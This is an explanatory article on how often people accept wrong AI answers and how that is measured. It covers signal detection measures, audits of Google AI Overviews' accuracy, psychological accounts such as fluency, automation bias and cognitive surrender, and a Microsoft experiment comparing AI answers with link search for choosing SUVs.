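# Over-reliance on AI answers: how often people miss errors and what helps them notice

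## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI answers means accepting a wrong answer from a language model. Language models are the programs that power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and write the short summaries that search engines now place above their results. Their errors can be hard to notice because a false sentence may sound as fluent and confident as a true one. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for plausible output that is false or that its source does not support. The damage depends on how many answers are wrong and how many of the wrong ones people accept, and researchers measure these two quantities in quite different ways.

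An AI answer is a single text that a language model writes by combining information, either in a chatbot or above search results. In the older link-based search, a search engine returns a list of web pages for the user to open and compare. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, gives "How long do I boil eggs?" as an example of a search that may now bring up an AI answer. With link-based search, the user might open two or three recipes, notice that the times differ because one cook starts the clock when the water boils and another when the eggs go in, and follow the recipe that matches her own method. An AI Overview, the summary that Google's Gemini models write and Google places above the links, gives her a paragraph with a time and a few citations. She can still open the cited pages, but she doesn't see how the information was chosen and compared.

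An AI answer can hide disagreement between its sources. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an Overview that gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. The Overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, and there was conflicting information among its sources. Someone who read those pages could have noticed the conflict, but the Overview showed only one year.

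### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. The invented counts below describe one user who asks an AI system 100 questions, 90 of which it answers correctly.

| | AI answer right (90) | AI answer wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | 81 | 6 |
| User rejects it | 9 | 4 |

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If a user accepts 6 of the 10 wrong answers, her over-reliance rate is 60%. If she rejects 9 of the 90 right answers, her under-reliance rate is 10%. Using the wrong denominator can make over-reliance look tiny (6 out of 100 questions) or make the AI system look much worse than it is.

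Counting correct decisions is also misleading when most answers are right, because a user who accepts everything will score well. This user decides correctly 85 times, by accepting 81 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Somebody who accepted every answer without reading it would decide correctly 90 times, despite an over-reliance rate of 100%.

The over-reliance rate can also mislead by itself. Suppose that after a designer adds a warning to the page, the share of wrong answers a user accepts falls from 60% to 22%, but the share of right answers she accepts also falls from 90% to 60%. The user has become more suspicious of all answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and her correct decisions have dropped from 85 in 100 to about 62.

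Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of the study of how people pick up faint signals, separates the two changes. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, written c, measures how inclined she is to accept any answer at all:

d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × (z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted))

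The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A d' of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and higher values mean the person is better at telling them apart. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means the person leans towards rejecting them.

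Before the warning, the user's two z values were 1.28 and 0.25. Afterwards they were 0.25 and −0.77. Her d' was about 1.0 both times, while her c moved from −0.77 to 0.26. The warning shifted her threshold and taught her nothing about which answers to doubt. Had she gone on accepting 90% of the right answers while cutting her acceptance of wrong ones to 20%, her d' would have doubled to about 2.1. (The formulas break down if somebody accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite, and analysts adjust the counts slightly to avoid this.)

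Two more measures cover what the table leaves out. Judgment suspension is declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", when unsure. Studies that make people either accept or reject an answer cannot record it, although it is often the sensible response outside the laboratory. Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often she is right. The user in the table accepted 87 answers, and 81 of them (93%) were correct. If she had reported 99% confidence in each, she would have been overconfident. At 93%, she would have been well calibrated, even though she accepted six errors.

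### Skepticism, verification and reliance

All of these rates describe the user's final decision, which doesn't show what they noticed before making it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer in their own name, separates the process into skepticism, verification and reliance, in that order. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, and the review distinguishes attempted from successful verification because a person may check and still miss the error. Reliance is the effect of the answer on what the user decides.

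On their account, skepticism can start in two ways. Something in the answer may seem wrong, such as an implausible number or a conflict with what the user already knows. Or the user may know that a certain kind of content, such as a drug dose or a legal citation, tends to be wrong or carries high stakes, and so check it more carefully even when the answer reads smoothly.

A user can doubt an answer and still accept it, so a wrong final decision does not prove that the user noticed nothing. Someone may doubt the 1987 date, check it against a travel blog that repeats the mistake, and accept it. The data then show one accepted wrong answer, the same as for a person who never doubted the date. Others have doubts but no time to check them. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, 77 people worked with a language model whose replies contained deliberate misinformation.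 Accepting the misinformation despite hesitation was one of the habits that distinguished the people who over-relied most.

Rejecting a wrong answer is just as ambiguous. A user may do so because she distrusts all AI, dislikes the answer's tone, or already believes, also wrongly, that the museum opened in 1988. Someone who rejects every answer has an over-reliance rate of zero, even if she has noticed no errors. Error detection in the strict sense means identifying that a particular answer, or part of it, is wrong. To measure this, experimenters have to ask participants to mark the faulty part, or at least compare how often they reject wrong answers with how often they reject right ones.

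Few studies go that far. All eighteen studies in the table compiled by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Only one, a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones, measures sensitivity and response bias as its outcome. The reviewers therefore treat the accuracy of a final decision as only an indirect sign of skepticism or verification. They recommend recording what people do before they decide, such as whether they open the sources, revise the answer or keep going back to the model. Their caution applies to much of the experimental literature. When researchers report that a design change "made people more critical", they have often seen only that people accepted fewer answers.

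### How often AI answers are wrong

In the most widely reported measurement, The New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder, 85% of the Overviews were correct in October and 91% in February.

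*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes the method. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages it cited. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, compared the Overview with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked each claim in the Overview against the cited passages. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question, so an Overview that gave the right year but got an additional fact wrong would still count as correct.

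The cited pages fully supported the answers much less often than the answers were correct. Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers 1,609 Overviews whose cited passages Oumi could retrieve. In 39% the answer was right and the passages supported every claim, while in 52% the answer was right but at least one claim lacked support. Oumi compared the two models on the 158 questions for which it had usable data from both rounds. The share of correct Overviews rose from 89% to 94%, and the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. (The Decoder gives the last two figures as shares of the correct answers only, but on that basis Webb's numbers would give about 42% and 60%.) The sample is small, but in the second round a user who clicked through to confirm a correct answer was less likely to find support for every claim.

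Google rejected the study. A spokesperson told the journalist Sabrina Ortiz that it "has serious holes" because one AI was grading another, the benchmark was full of errors, and its questions did not resemble what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*). Google also told the Times that most of the published examples were "unrealistic searches" (Popular Science, *Study*).

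These objections differ in strength. Judging correctness was fairly simple because the AI judge could compare each answer with a known one. Checking for support is harder, and Oumi seems to have validated little of that by hand. Webb mentions a sample of 25 accurate Overviews. On errors in the benchmark, Google prefers a cleaned version with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. Though small next to 91% accuracy, that gap is a third of the 9% error rate, so mistakes in the reference answers could account for a substantial part of the errors.

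The complaint about realism is the strongest. SimpleQA includes only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so it leans towards obscure facts. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this point was "somewhat valid" but insisted that outsiders must be able to test such products. Everyday questions may well be easier. Many also have no single correct answer, and SimpleQA cannot test models on those.

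In an independent study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The team split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Of all claims, 11.0% lacked consistent support: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that conflicted with one another. One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

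The study treats 11% as an upper limit because its software could not read social media posts and videos, and weather pages had often changed by the time it fetched them. If every doubtful claim in Overviews that cited social media were sound, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The study tests only whether claims agree with their sources, and a claim can match its source and be false, or lack a source and be true.

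The newest measurement comes closer to testing whether answers are true, in a field where errors are dangerous. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection for which physicians had written marking criteria, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. Of the 861 Overviews to which a general check for factual errors applied, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 Overviews, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can turn toxic within days, and 22.2% of these Overviews contained a claim they had named. The figure was 28% among Overviews that had passed the general check. GPT-4.1 did the marking, though in a test sample it agreed with physicians slightly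 better than they agreed with one another. The questions are longer than most searches, so the results apply better to detailed medical questions than to quick ones.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check (margin of error 45% to 69%). Xu and colleagues had found about 95% support for health claims. Simpler questions and a different checking model probably explain much of the gap, so neither number should be treated as the general rate. Overviews whose sources supported them were no more accurate, by the physicians' criteria, than the others.

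None of these audits tested whether links would have served people better. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made that comparison in a small test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories from Chinese, Iranian and Russian sources. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than traditional search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The error rate therefore depends on the product as well as the question.

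### Why a lower error rate can leave people accepting many errors

The over-reliance rate counts only the wrong answers, so it carries no information about how many there are. If an AI system erred once in a thousand answers and its users accepted that one every time, the error rate would be 0.1% and the over-reliance rate 100%. The number of errors that reach a user's decisions is the product of three terms:

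accepted errors = number of questions × error rate × over-reliance rate

The invented user above accepts 6 wrong answers per hundred questions (100 × 10% × 60%). If errors fall from 15% to 9% of answers, as in Oumi's two rounds, and people still accept half of them, accepted errors fall from 7.5 to 4.5 per hundred questions. If the over-reliance rate instead rises from 50% to 83%, accepted errors stay at about 7.5.

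There is reason to expect over-reliance to rise as AI systems improve, because checking finds fewer mistakes for the same effort. A person who checked every answer would find a mistake about once in seven checks at a 15% error rate, but only once in eleven at 9%. It is then reasonable to check less, and a fluent answer in a single voice also makes people less inclined to check. As a result, they are less likely to catch the errors that remain. Experiments are needed to test whether over-reliance does rise.

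In those experiments, a participant who reads twenty answers at a 9% error rate sees about two wrong ones, too few to measure her over-reliance. Many experimenters therefore use planted errors, which are wrong answers shown on purpose. The share of planted errors that participants accept gives a usable over-reliance rate, but mistakes are far more common in these experiments than in everyday use, which may make participants warier. The error rate has to come from audits such as those of Oumi or Agnoli and colleagues, and multiplying it by the over-reliance rate combines figures from different people, questions and models.

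Popular Science estimated that Google shows tens of millions of questionable answers an hour, assuming that each of its five trillion searches a year produces an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 13.7% of searches, which lowers the estimate to about seven million an hour. That figure still relies on the error rate from SimpleQA, and it counts only the wrong answers shown. Nobody knows how many of them people believed.

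Some accepted errors also do more harm than others. A wrong interval between blood tests can poison a patient, which is far more serious than a wrong time for boiling eggs. Rejecting correct answers can be harmful too. Agnoli and colleagues found that, for 413 questions describing possible emergencies, 94.9% of Overviews directed the person to care with appropriate urgency. A reader who had learned to dismiss all Overviews would have missed that advice.

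## Why a fluent answer in a single voice is believed

Psychologists developed most explanations of over-reliance before chatbots existed, while studying trivia statements, lies and aircraft automation. Researchers now apply them to AI answers. The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people mistake smooth prose for truth, a designer might mark the doubtful sentences. If they skip checking because it takes too long, a link that opens at the relevant paragraph would help more.

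### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands something, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect fluency, including the contrast between letters and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, none of which affects whether a statement is true.

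In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in strong blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

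Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* that easy-to-read statements seemed only slightly truer than harder ones (d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). At that size, a typical easy-to-read statement seems truer than about 55% of the harder ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Other experiments on visual ease have found values of d from about 0.1 to 1.65, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

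Repetition has a more reliable effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated across sessions. The students came to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. The usual explanation is that people process a statement more easily when they have met it before. A meta-analysis of 70 studies, cited by Silva and colleagues, put the effect at d = 0.49, enough for a typical repeated statement to seem truer than about 69% of new ones. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cautions that most such studies did not test whether repetition raises belief in particular or makes people rate a statement higher on everything, including how much they like it.

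Trusting a familiar statement is often sensible. The ice cream cone made its American debut in one year, but people could name many wrong ones. Silva and colleagues argue that if people mostly pass on what they believe, the true year should turn up more often than any single false one. A language model that gave the same wrong year to everyone who asked would remove that advantage.

People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. Unkelbach (2007) gave participants feedback on easy statements, with the true ones always in faint colours and the false ones always in strong colours. Afterwards, participants judged faint statements more likely to be true, even when they did not know the answer. Silva and colleagues repeated the training with 45 students and found that the link was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition. In both studies, the false statements shared a feature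 that participants could learn to spot. AI answers lack such a pattern because correct and hallucinated replies can be equally fluent and confident, as Blanchard and colleagues point out.

This research is also hard to apply to chatbots because their text is nearly always fluent. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) asked people to judge claims such as "The liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium", some with a photograph beside them. A related photograph made a claim seem truer and an unrelated one made it seem falser. Both effects disappeared when each participant saw only one kind of claim (with a related photograph, an unrelated one or none). The results suggest that ease of processing influences judgment when it differs from what a person expects. Someone who reads chatbot replies all day may therefore expect fluent prose and give it no extra credit, but an AI answer may be more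 impressive after three badly written web pages.

To test the fluency explanation, an experimenter could rewrite a wrong answer in clumsy but clear prose without changing its claims. If people accepted both versions equally often, fluency would not be the cause. If only people who saw both versions accepted the smooth one more often, that would support the narrower account of Newman and colleagues.

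### The presumption of honesty in conversation

A chatbot answers questions as a person would, and people rarely ask whether a helpful person is telling the truth. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because speakers generally try to say what they believe. Similarly, in his theory of deception, truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argued that people presume what others tell them is basically honest, which makes communication efficient. They begin to judge honesty when something prompts them, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie.

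Two findings support the theory. *When to believe lies*, Levine's essay for the philosophy website IAI, summarises hundreds of experiments in which people tried to sort truths from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and they believed more often than they doubted, even after being warned about lies. The presumption of honesty is also usually correct. In Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021), 632 people reported 116,366 lies over 91 days. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% of those were little white lies.

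Blanchard and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund wants the refund and has no interest in evaluating the reply. She would check it only if something about it bothered her.

Levine's theory is about honesty between people, however, and a model that gives the wrong year is not lying in the ordinary sense. The user has no guilty motive to look for, and she may have good reason to doubt the chatbot even if she is certain it does not want to deceive her. The theory can explain over-reliance on AI answers only if people presume competence as well as honesty, which the experiments on lying did not test.

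Levine's critics also doubt that people have a fixed default of believing others. The psychologist Chris Street argues that when cues are poor, people make an informed guess that suits the situation. Guessing "honest" is a good strategy when most statements are honest. On his account, someone who learns that half of a chatbot's answers are wrong should stop leaning towards belief. Levine's participants kept leaning that way even after being forewarned, which supports the idea of a default, though they may simply have relied on their everyday experience.

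For AI answers, the conversational explanation would be in trouble if people questioned smooth, consistent replies as often as replies that contradicted themselves.

### What a single text leaves out

Another possibility is that readers are no more gullible with AI answers than with web pages, but find less in the answers to be suspicious about. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made this argument about search in their 2022 paper *Situating Search*. They argued that when a system replaces searching with finished answers, people lose the activity through which they verify information and learn to judge sources. Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein had earlier described the "dilemma of the direct answer", in which the user must choose between convenience and diligence.

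The AI Overview about the Bob Marley Museum hid a disagreement in this way. A page of links would have shown the disagreement, along with who published each page and when. Suppose a visitor wants to know whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the links show her the museum's own site, updated this month, with the words "closed Mondays", above a 2019 travel blog that mentions a Monday visit. She can tell which source to believe without having set out to check anything. An AI answer that relied on the blog would tell her that the museum is open daily.

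Rewriting also removes differences in style. A careless blog and an official notice come out in the same voice, so the blog's poor spelling no longer gives the reader a reason to doubt it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, describes how a text may drift from its original meaning when a user asks a model to make it easier to read. Citations restore only some of the lost information. They show where a claim came from, but not that two other pages gave a different date.

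If people over-rely on AI answers because the answers leave out publishers, dates and conflicting sources, then adding this information without changing the wording should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d') should rise. If people who see this information do no better, either because they ignore it or because it doesn't help, then its absence can't explain over-reliance.

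### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's research on automated decision aids in the 1990s established the term "automation bias". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that several governments commissioned, defines it as over-relying on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. Research in aviation and monitoring found that it leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice from the system, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

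Most research on AI answers concerns errors of commission, such as accepting a wrong date. Errors of omission are harder to see. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can combine two medicines, and it mentions drowsiness but leaves out a dangerous interaction. Every sentence in the reply is true, so a researcher who scores each sentence as true or false would miss the mistake she made by relying on it.

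The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two possible reasons why people follow bad advice from automated systems: they overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts also strongly predicts following such advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on earlier work that treats complacency as an attention problem. People watch a task less closely after handing it to a machine, so they are less likely to notice what the machine leaves out.

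In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed a strict measure of automation bias. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, they count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This works well for a pathologist who examines a slide before seeing the AI's opinion, but less well for someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opened, since she usually doesn't know the answer beforehand. She then has no correct judgment to abandon and may have no contradictory information to discount. Over-reliance in ordinary question answering therefore often doesn't fit Goddard's stricter sense of automation bias.

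Research on labels gives little support to the idea that people follow a wrong answer more readily because they believe it came from a machine rather than a person. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts could not reliably tell which ones a language model had written. When told how each abstract was produced, they rated those that people had written, or that a model had only edited, above those a model had generated. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or human-written. But rating a text that somebody else has published is different from asking an assistant for help and following its advice. These studies are therefore stronger evidence against a general deference to machines than against automation bias in people who choose to consult one.

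### The cost of checking

A user who accepts an answer without checking it may have decided that a check isn't worth the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this idea to AI advice in a 2023 study in which people solved mazes with simulated AI help.

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the time lost by accepting an error, k the time a check takes, and s the share of errors that a check catches.

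expected cost of accepting = p × L

expected cost of checking = k + p × (1 − s) × L

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong (p = 0.1), a check takes 2 minutes, and it catches 8 errors in 10. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Cost of an accepted error | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | accept |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | either |
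| 60 | 6.0 | 3.2 | check |
| 600 | 60.0 | 14.0 | check |

If an error would waste ten minutes, checking every answer takes more than twice as much time overall as accepting every answer. Checking saves time only when an error would waste more than 25 minutes, which is k ÷ (p × s). If an error would waste a full working day, accepting the answer unchecked is a poor choice, even though the answer is just as likely to be right.

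The threshold depends on how often the system is wrong and how long a check takes. If only one answer in fifty is wrong, the threshold rises from 25 minutes to 125. If a direct link to the supporting sentence cuts the check to 30 seconds, it falls from 25 minutes to about 6. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources may help because they make checking faster, whereas an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

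People who reason this way can still go wrong. They have to estimate p, and they can't learn from undiscovered errors that their estimate was too low. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one an error would harm. A clerk who copies a wrong dose into a leaflet without checking saves two minutes, but the patient bears the risk.

The explanation that people skip checks to save time would be wrong if they checked no more often when mistakes became more serious or checks became quicker. Someone who skips a check because it isn't worth two minutes should still know that the answer may be wrong. In the example above, she should be about 90% sure that it is right. If she is certain, saving time doesn't fully explain why she skipped the check.

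### Tri-System Theory

The newest explanation was written with chatbots in mind. Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which they describe as external to the brain, automated, data-driven and dynamic (it responds to the person and the situation in real time).

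Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using a chatbot, cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. Suppose a person is given this puzzle: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5. In cognitive offloading, she works on the puzzle, asks the chatbot for help and weighs the reply against her own reasoning. In cognitive surrender, she glances at the puzzle, asks the chatbot and adopts its reply as her own without checking it. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which she pastes in the question without thinking about it at all.

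They don't think surrender is always irrational, since deferring to a system better than oneself can be the best policy. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. They expect people who surrender to rarely reject the chatbot's advice, give shorter justifications and be overconfident. In their experiments, access to an assistant raised participants' confidence even though about half of its answers were wrong, which an explanation based only on effort would not predict.

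Whether surrender differs from automation bias is disputed. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission or commission, while surrender is a broader "disposition of epistemic dependence" in which people stop deliberating. Jim Shimabukuro, editor of the online *ETC Journal*, argues in a commentary he wrote with help from the AI model Claude that they assert this difference without demonstrating it, and that they offer no behaviour that their theory predicts and automation bias does not. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes automation bias as giving too much weight to automated recommendations, verifying less and inheriting the system's errors, which is close to a definition of surrender.

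The way Shaw and Nave score their experiments adds to the difficulty, because they measure reliance and infer from it how much thinking took place. They count a participant who consults the assistant as surrendering if she follows its wrong answer, and as offloading if she rejects it and answers correctly. But someone who studies the assistant's faulty explanation carefully and finds it convincing would count as having surrendered. Someone who already knows the answer, consults the assistant out of curiosity and ignores it would count as having offloaded.

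Their best attempt at a separate test gave participants immediate feedback on each answer. If people defer only because they think the assistant is accurate, learning of its mistakes should make them defer less. Participants did defer less, but much of their deference remained. That result is consistent with surrender, but also with participants finding the puzzles hard and seeing no better option than the assistant. The term also has no settled meaning. Blanchard and colleagues describe a paper by Kim and colleagues that uses "cognitive surrender" for the end state of a long slide into dependence on AI, which one laboratory session cannot show.

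### Which explanations experiments can separate

Every explanation here predicts that people will accept some wrong answers, so the over-reliance rate alone cannot distinguish between them. Fluency and lost cues are the easiest pair to separate, because experimenters can change the prose while keeping the sources the same, or the reverse. They can separate automation bias from both by showing the same text under a person's name and under a machine's.

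The presumption of honesty and the effort of checking are harder to distinguish as explanations. Raising the stakes of an error should make a person who weighs that effort check more, even if nothing in the answer looks wrong, while a person who believes by default would need a reason for doubt. But high stakes can also make people suspicious. Researchers cannot yet distinguish automation bias from cognitive surrender at all. To do so, they would need to record whether people deliberate before accepting an answer, and state in advance what pattern would indicate each one.

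The explanations can also work together. A smooth answer may lead a person to underestimate the chance of an error, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Skipping the check would then be a sensible way to save time, given her mistaken estimate. So an experiment that found evidence that people weigh whether checking is worth the time would not rule out an effect of fluency.

### What is specific to AI

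People believed fluent nonsense from other people long before chatbots, and none of the experiments on repeated trivia involved a language model. One difference may be that AI makes good prose easy to produce. A clear, detailed, well-organised page used to take a human writer time and some knowledge of the subject, so its quality was weak evidence that the writer had taken care. *Beyond "Made with AI"* describes a "Fluency Trap" in which AI produces such prose with almost no effort, but readers still trust it as if it had taken work. In an experiment with 81 participants, fluent hallucinations received an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to prove that readers never notice a difference, but true text did not score higher.

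*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with human advisors. In the study, either a person or a language model tried to persuade participants to accept an answer. A record of helpful advice made the language model more persuasive but had no such effect for the human advisors. Arguing for the correct answer helped the human advisors most clearly. This suggests that people judged a human advisor's case more on its merits and let an AI's earlier good answers count in favour of its later ones, which is a dangerous habit with a system that is usually right. But the language model's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones, with a median of 237 characters against 56, so its persuasiveness may come partly from their length rather than from its being a machine.

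## Experiments that compare AI answers with lists of links

If AI answers hide the cues that would make a reader suspicious, people who work from links should avoid some errors that people who work from AI answers accept. Since 2023, several teams have tested this by giving people the same questions and different tools. AI users usually finished sooner, and their average accuracy was often as good as that of link users, but they were less accurate on questions that the AI got wrong.

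### Choosing between two SUVs

The most informative of these experiments, run by Microsoft Research in spring 2023, is reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025; LLM stands for large language model). The researchers recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant played the owner of a city delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, because it could carry more packages and still fit into a small parking space. The researchers defined cargo space as the room behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down, so each pair had one right answer.

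The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two tools. One was a search engine built on Bing that returned links with short descriptions. The other used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write answers from what the model had learned in training, without searching the web or citing sources, and it treated each question separately. Participants had to ask at least one question for each choice and could ask up to ten.

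For the first four choices, the researchers drew random pairs from eight popular SUVs, about which GPT-3.5 was usually right. The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats down. As a result, it ranked the 4Runner as the smaller SUV when it was the roomier one.

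An invented example shows how this can reverse the choice. Suppose one SUV is 190 inches long and holds 90 cubic feet with the seats down but 47 with them up. Its rival is 182 inches long and holds 63 cubic feet with the seats down. With the seats down, the first SUV has more cargo space per inch of length, 0.47 cubic feet against 0.35. If the AI uses 47 cubic feet by mistake, the first SUV's figure drops to 0.25 and the rival looks better. The mistake is hard to spot because 47 is a true figure for that vehicle. A specification page would probably list both figures with labels, so a reader could see that there were two.

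On the four easy choices, AI users were right 95.3% of the time and people with links 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the 4Runner choice, AI users were right 47% of the time and people with links 93%. The groups were small, but the margins of error (34% to 61% for AI users, 76% to 98% for people with links) do not overlap.

AI users took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people with links. AI users also rated the experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10. Both groups rated their results as highly reliable, with no measurable difference between them, even though many AI users had just received a wrong figure.

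### What the AI users asked

None of the 51 AI users caught the mistake, even though their accuracy was 47%. Spatharioti and colleagues found this by reading the questions the users had typed for the 4Runner choice.

| Questions asked | People | Received a wrong answer | Chose the wrong SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 51 | 27 | 27 |

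All 27 people who received a wrong answer followed it, an over-reliance rate of 100%. None of them reworded the question or asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement. The other 24 people received a right answer and followed it. The 47% figure is the share of people (24 of 51) to whom GPT-3.5 gave the right answer.

Whether people got a wrong answer depended largely on how they asked. Of those who asked only once, most of the 23 who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's question, while the 7 who got a right answer tended to put it in their own words. The pasted question required GPT-3.5 to recall four measurements, work out two ratios and compare them in a single reply. Someone who asks four questions can look up each measurement separately.

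The 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers from the start, so they had no errors to catch and should not be credited with careful checking. Asking in small steps protected them because GPT-3.5 answered simple questions about these vehicles better than compound ones. That may not hold for other subjects, and asking in small steps is a different skill from noticing that an answer is wrong.

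People with links also seem to have avoided the error without checking for it. Many landed on a page that compared the two vehicles. Others searched for one vehicle at a time, which was slow but almost always led them to the right choice.

### How far the SUV result reaches

The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the tool probably caused the gap. But the gap comes from a single error, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 was prone to it. They also put it last, after four choices on which the AI had usually been right, which they note made over-reliance more likely. The result doesn't show how often AI users choose badly in ordinary life, and a more obvious error might not have fooled everyone.

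Participants also had little reason to be careful. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they were paid a flat $4 with no bonus for accuracy. They lost no money for a wrong choice, and asking a second question took time, so accepting the first answer was a reasonable way to earn the money. The researchers reply that bonuses might have tempted people to look for answers outside the experiment, and that random assignment should have spread any lack of effort evenly across the two groups. That is true, but the same lack of effort could do more harm with the AI tool, because people with links had to open a page and find the figures before they could answer, whereas people with the AI tool had an answer after one paste.

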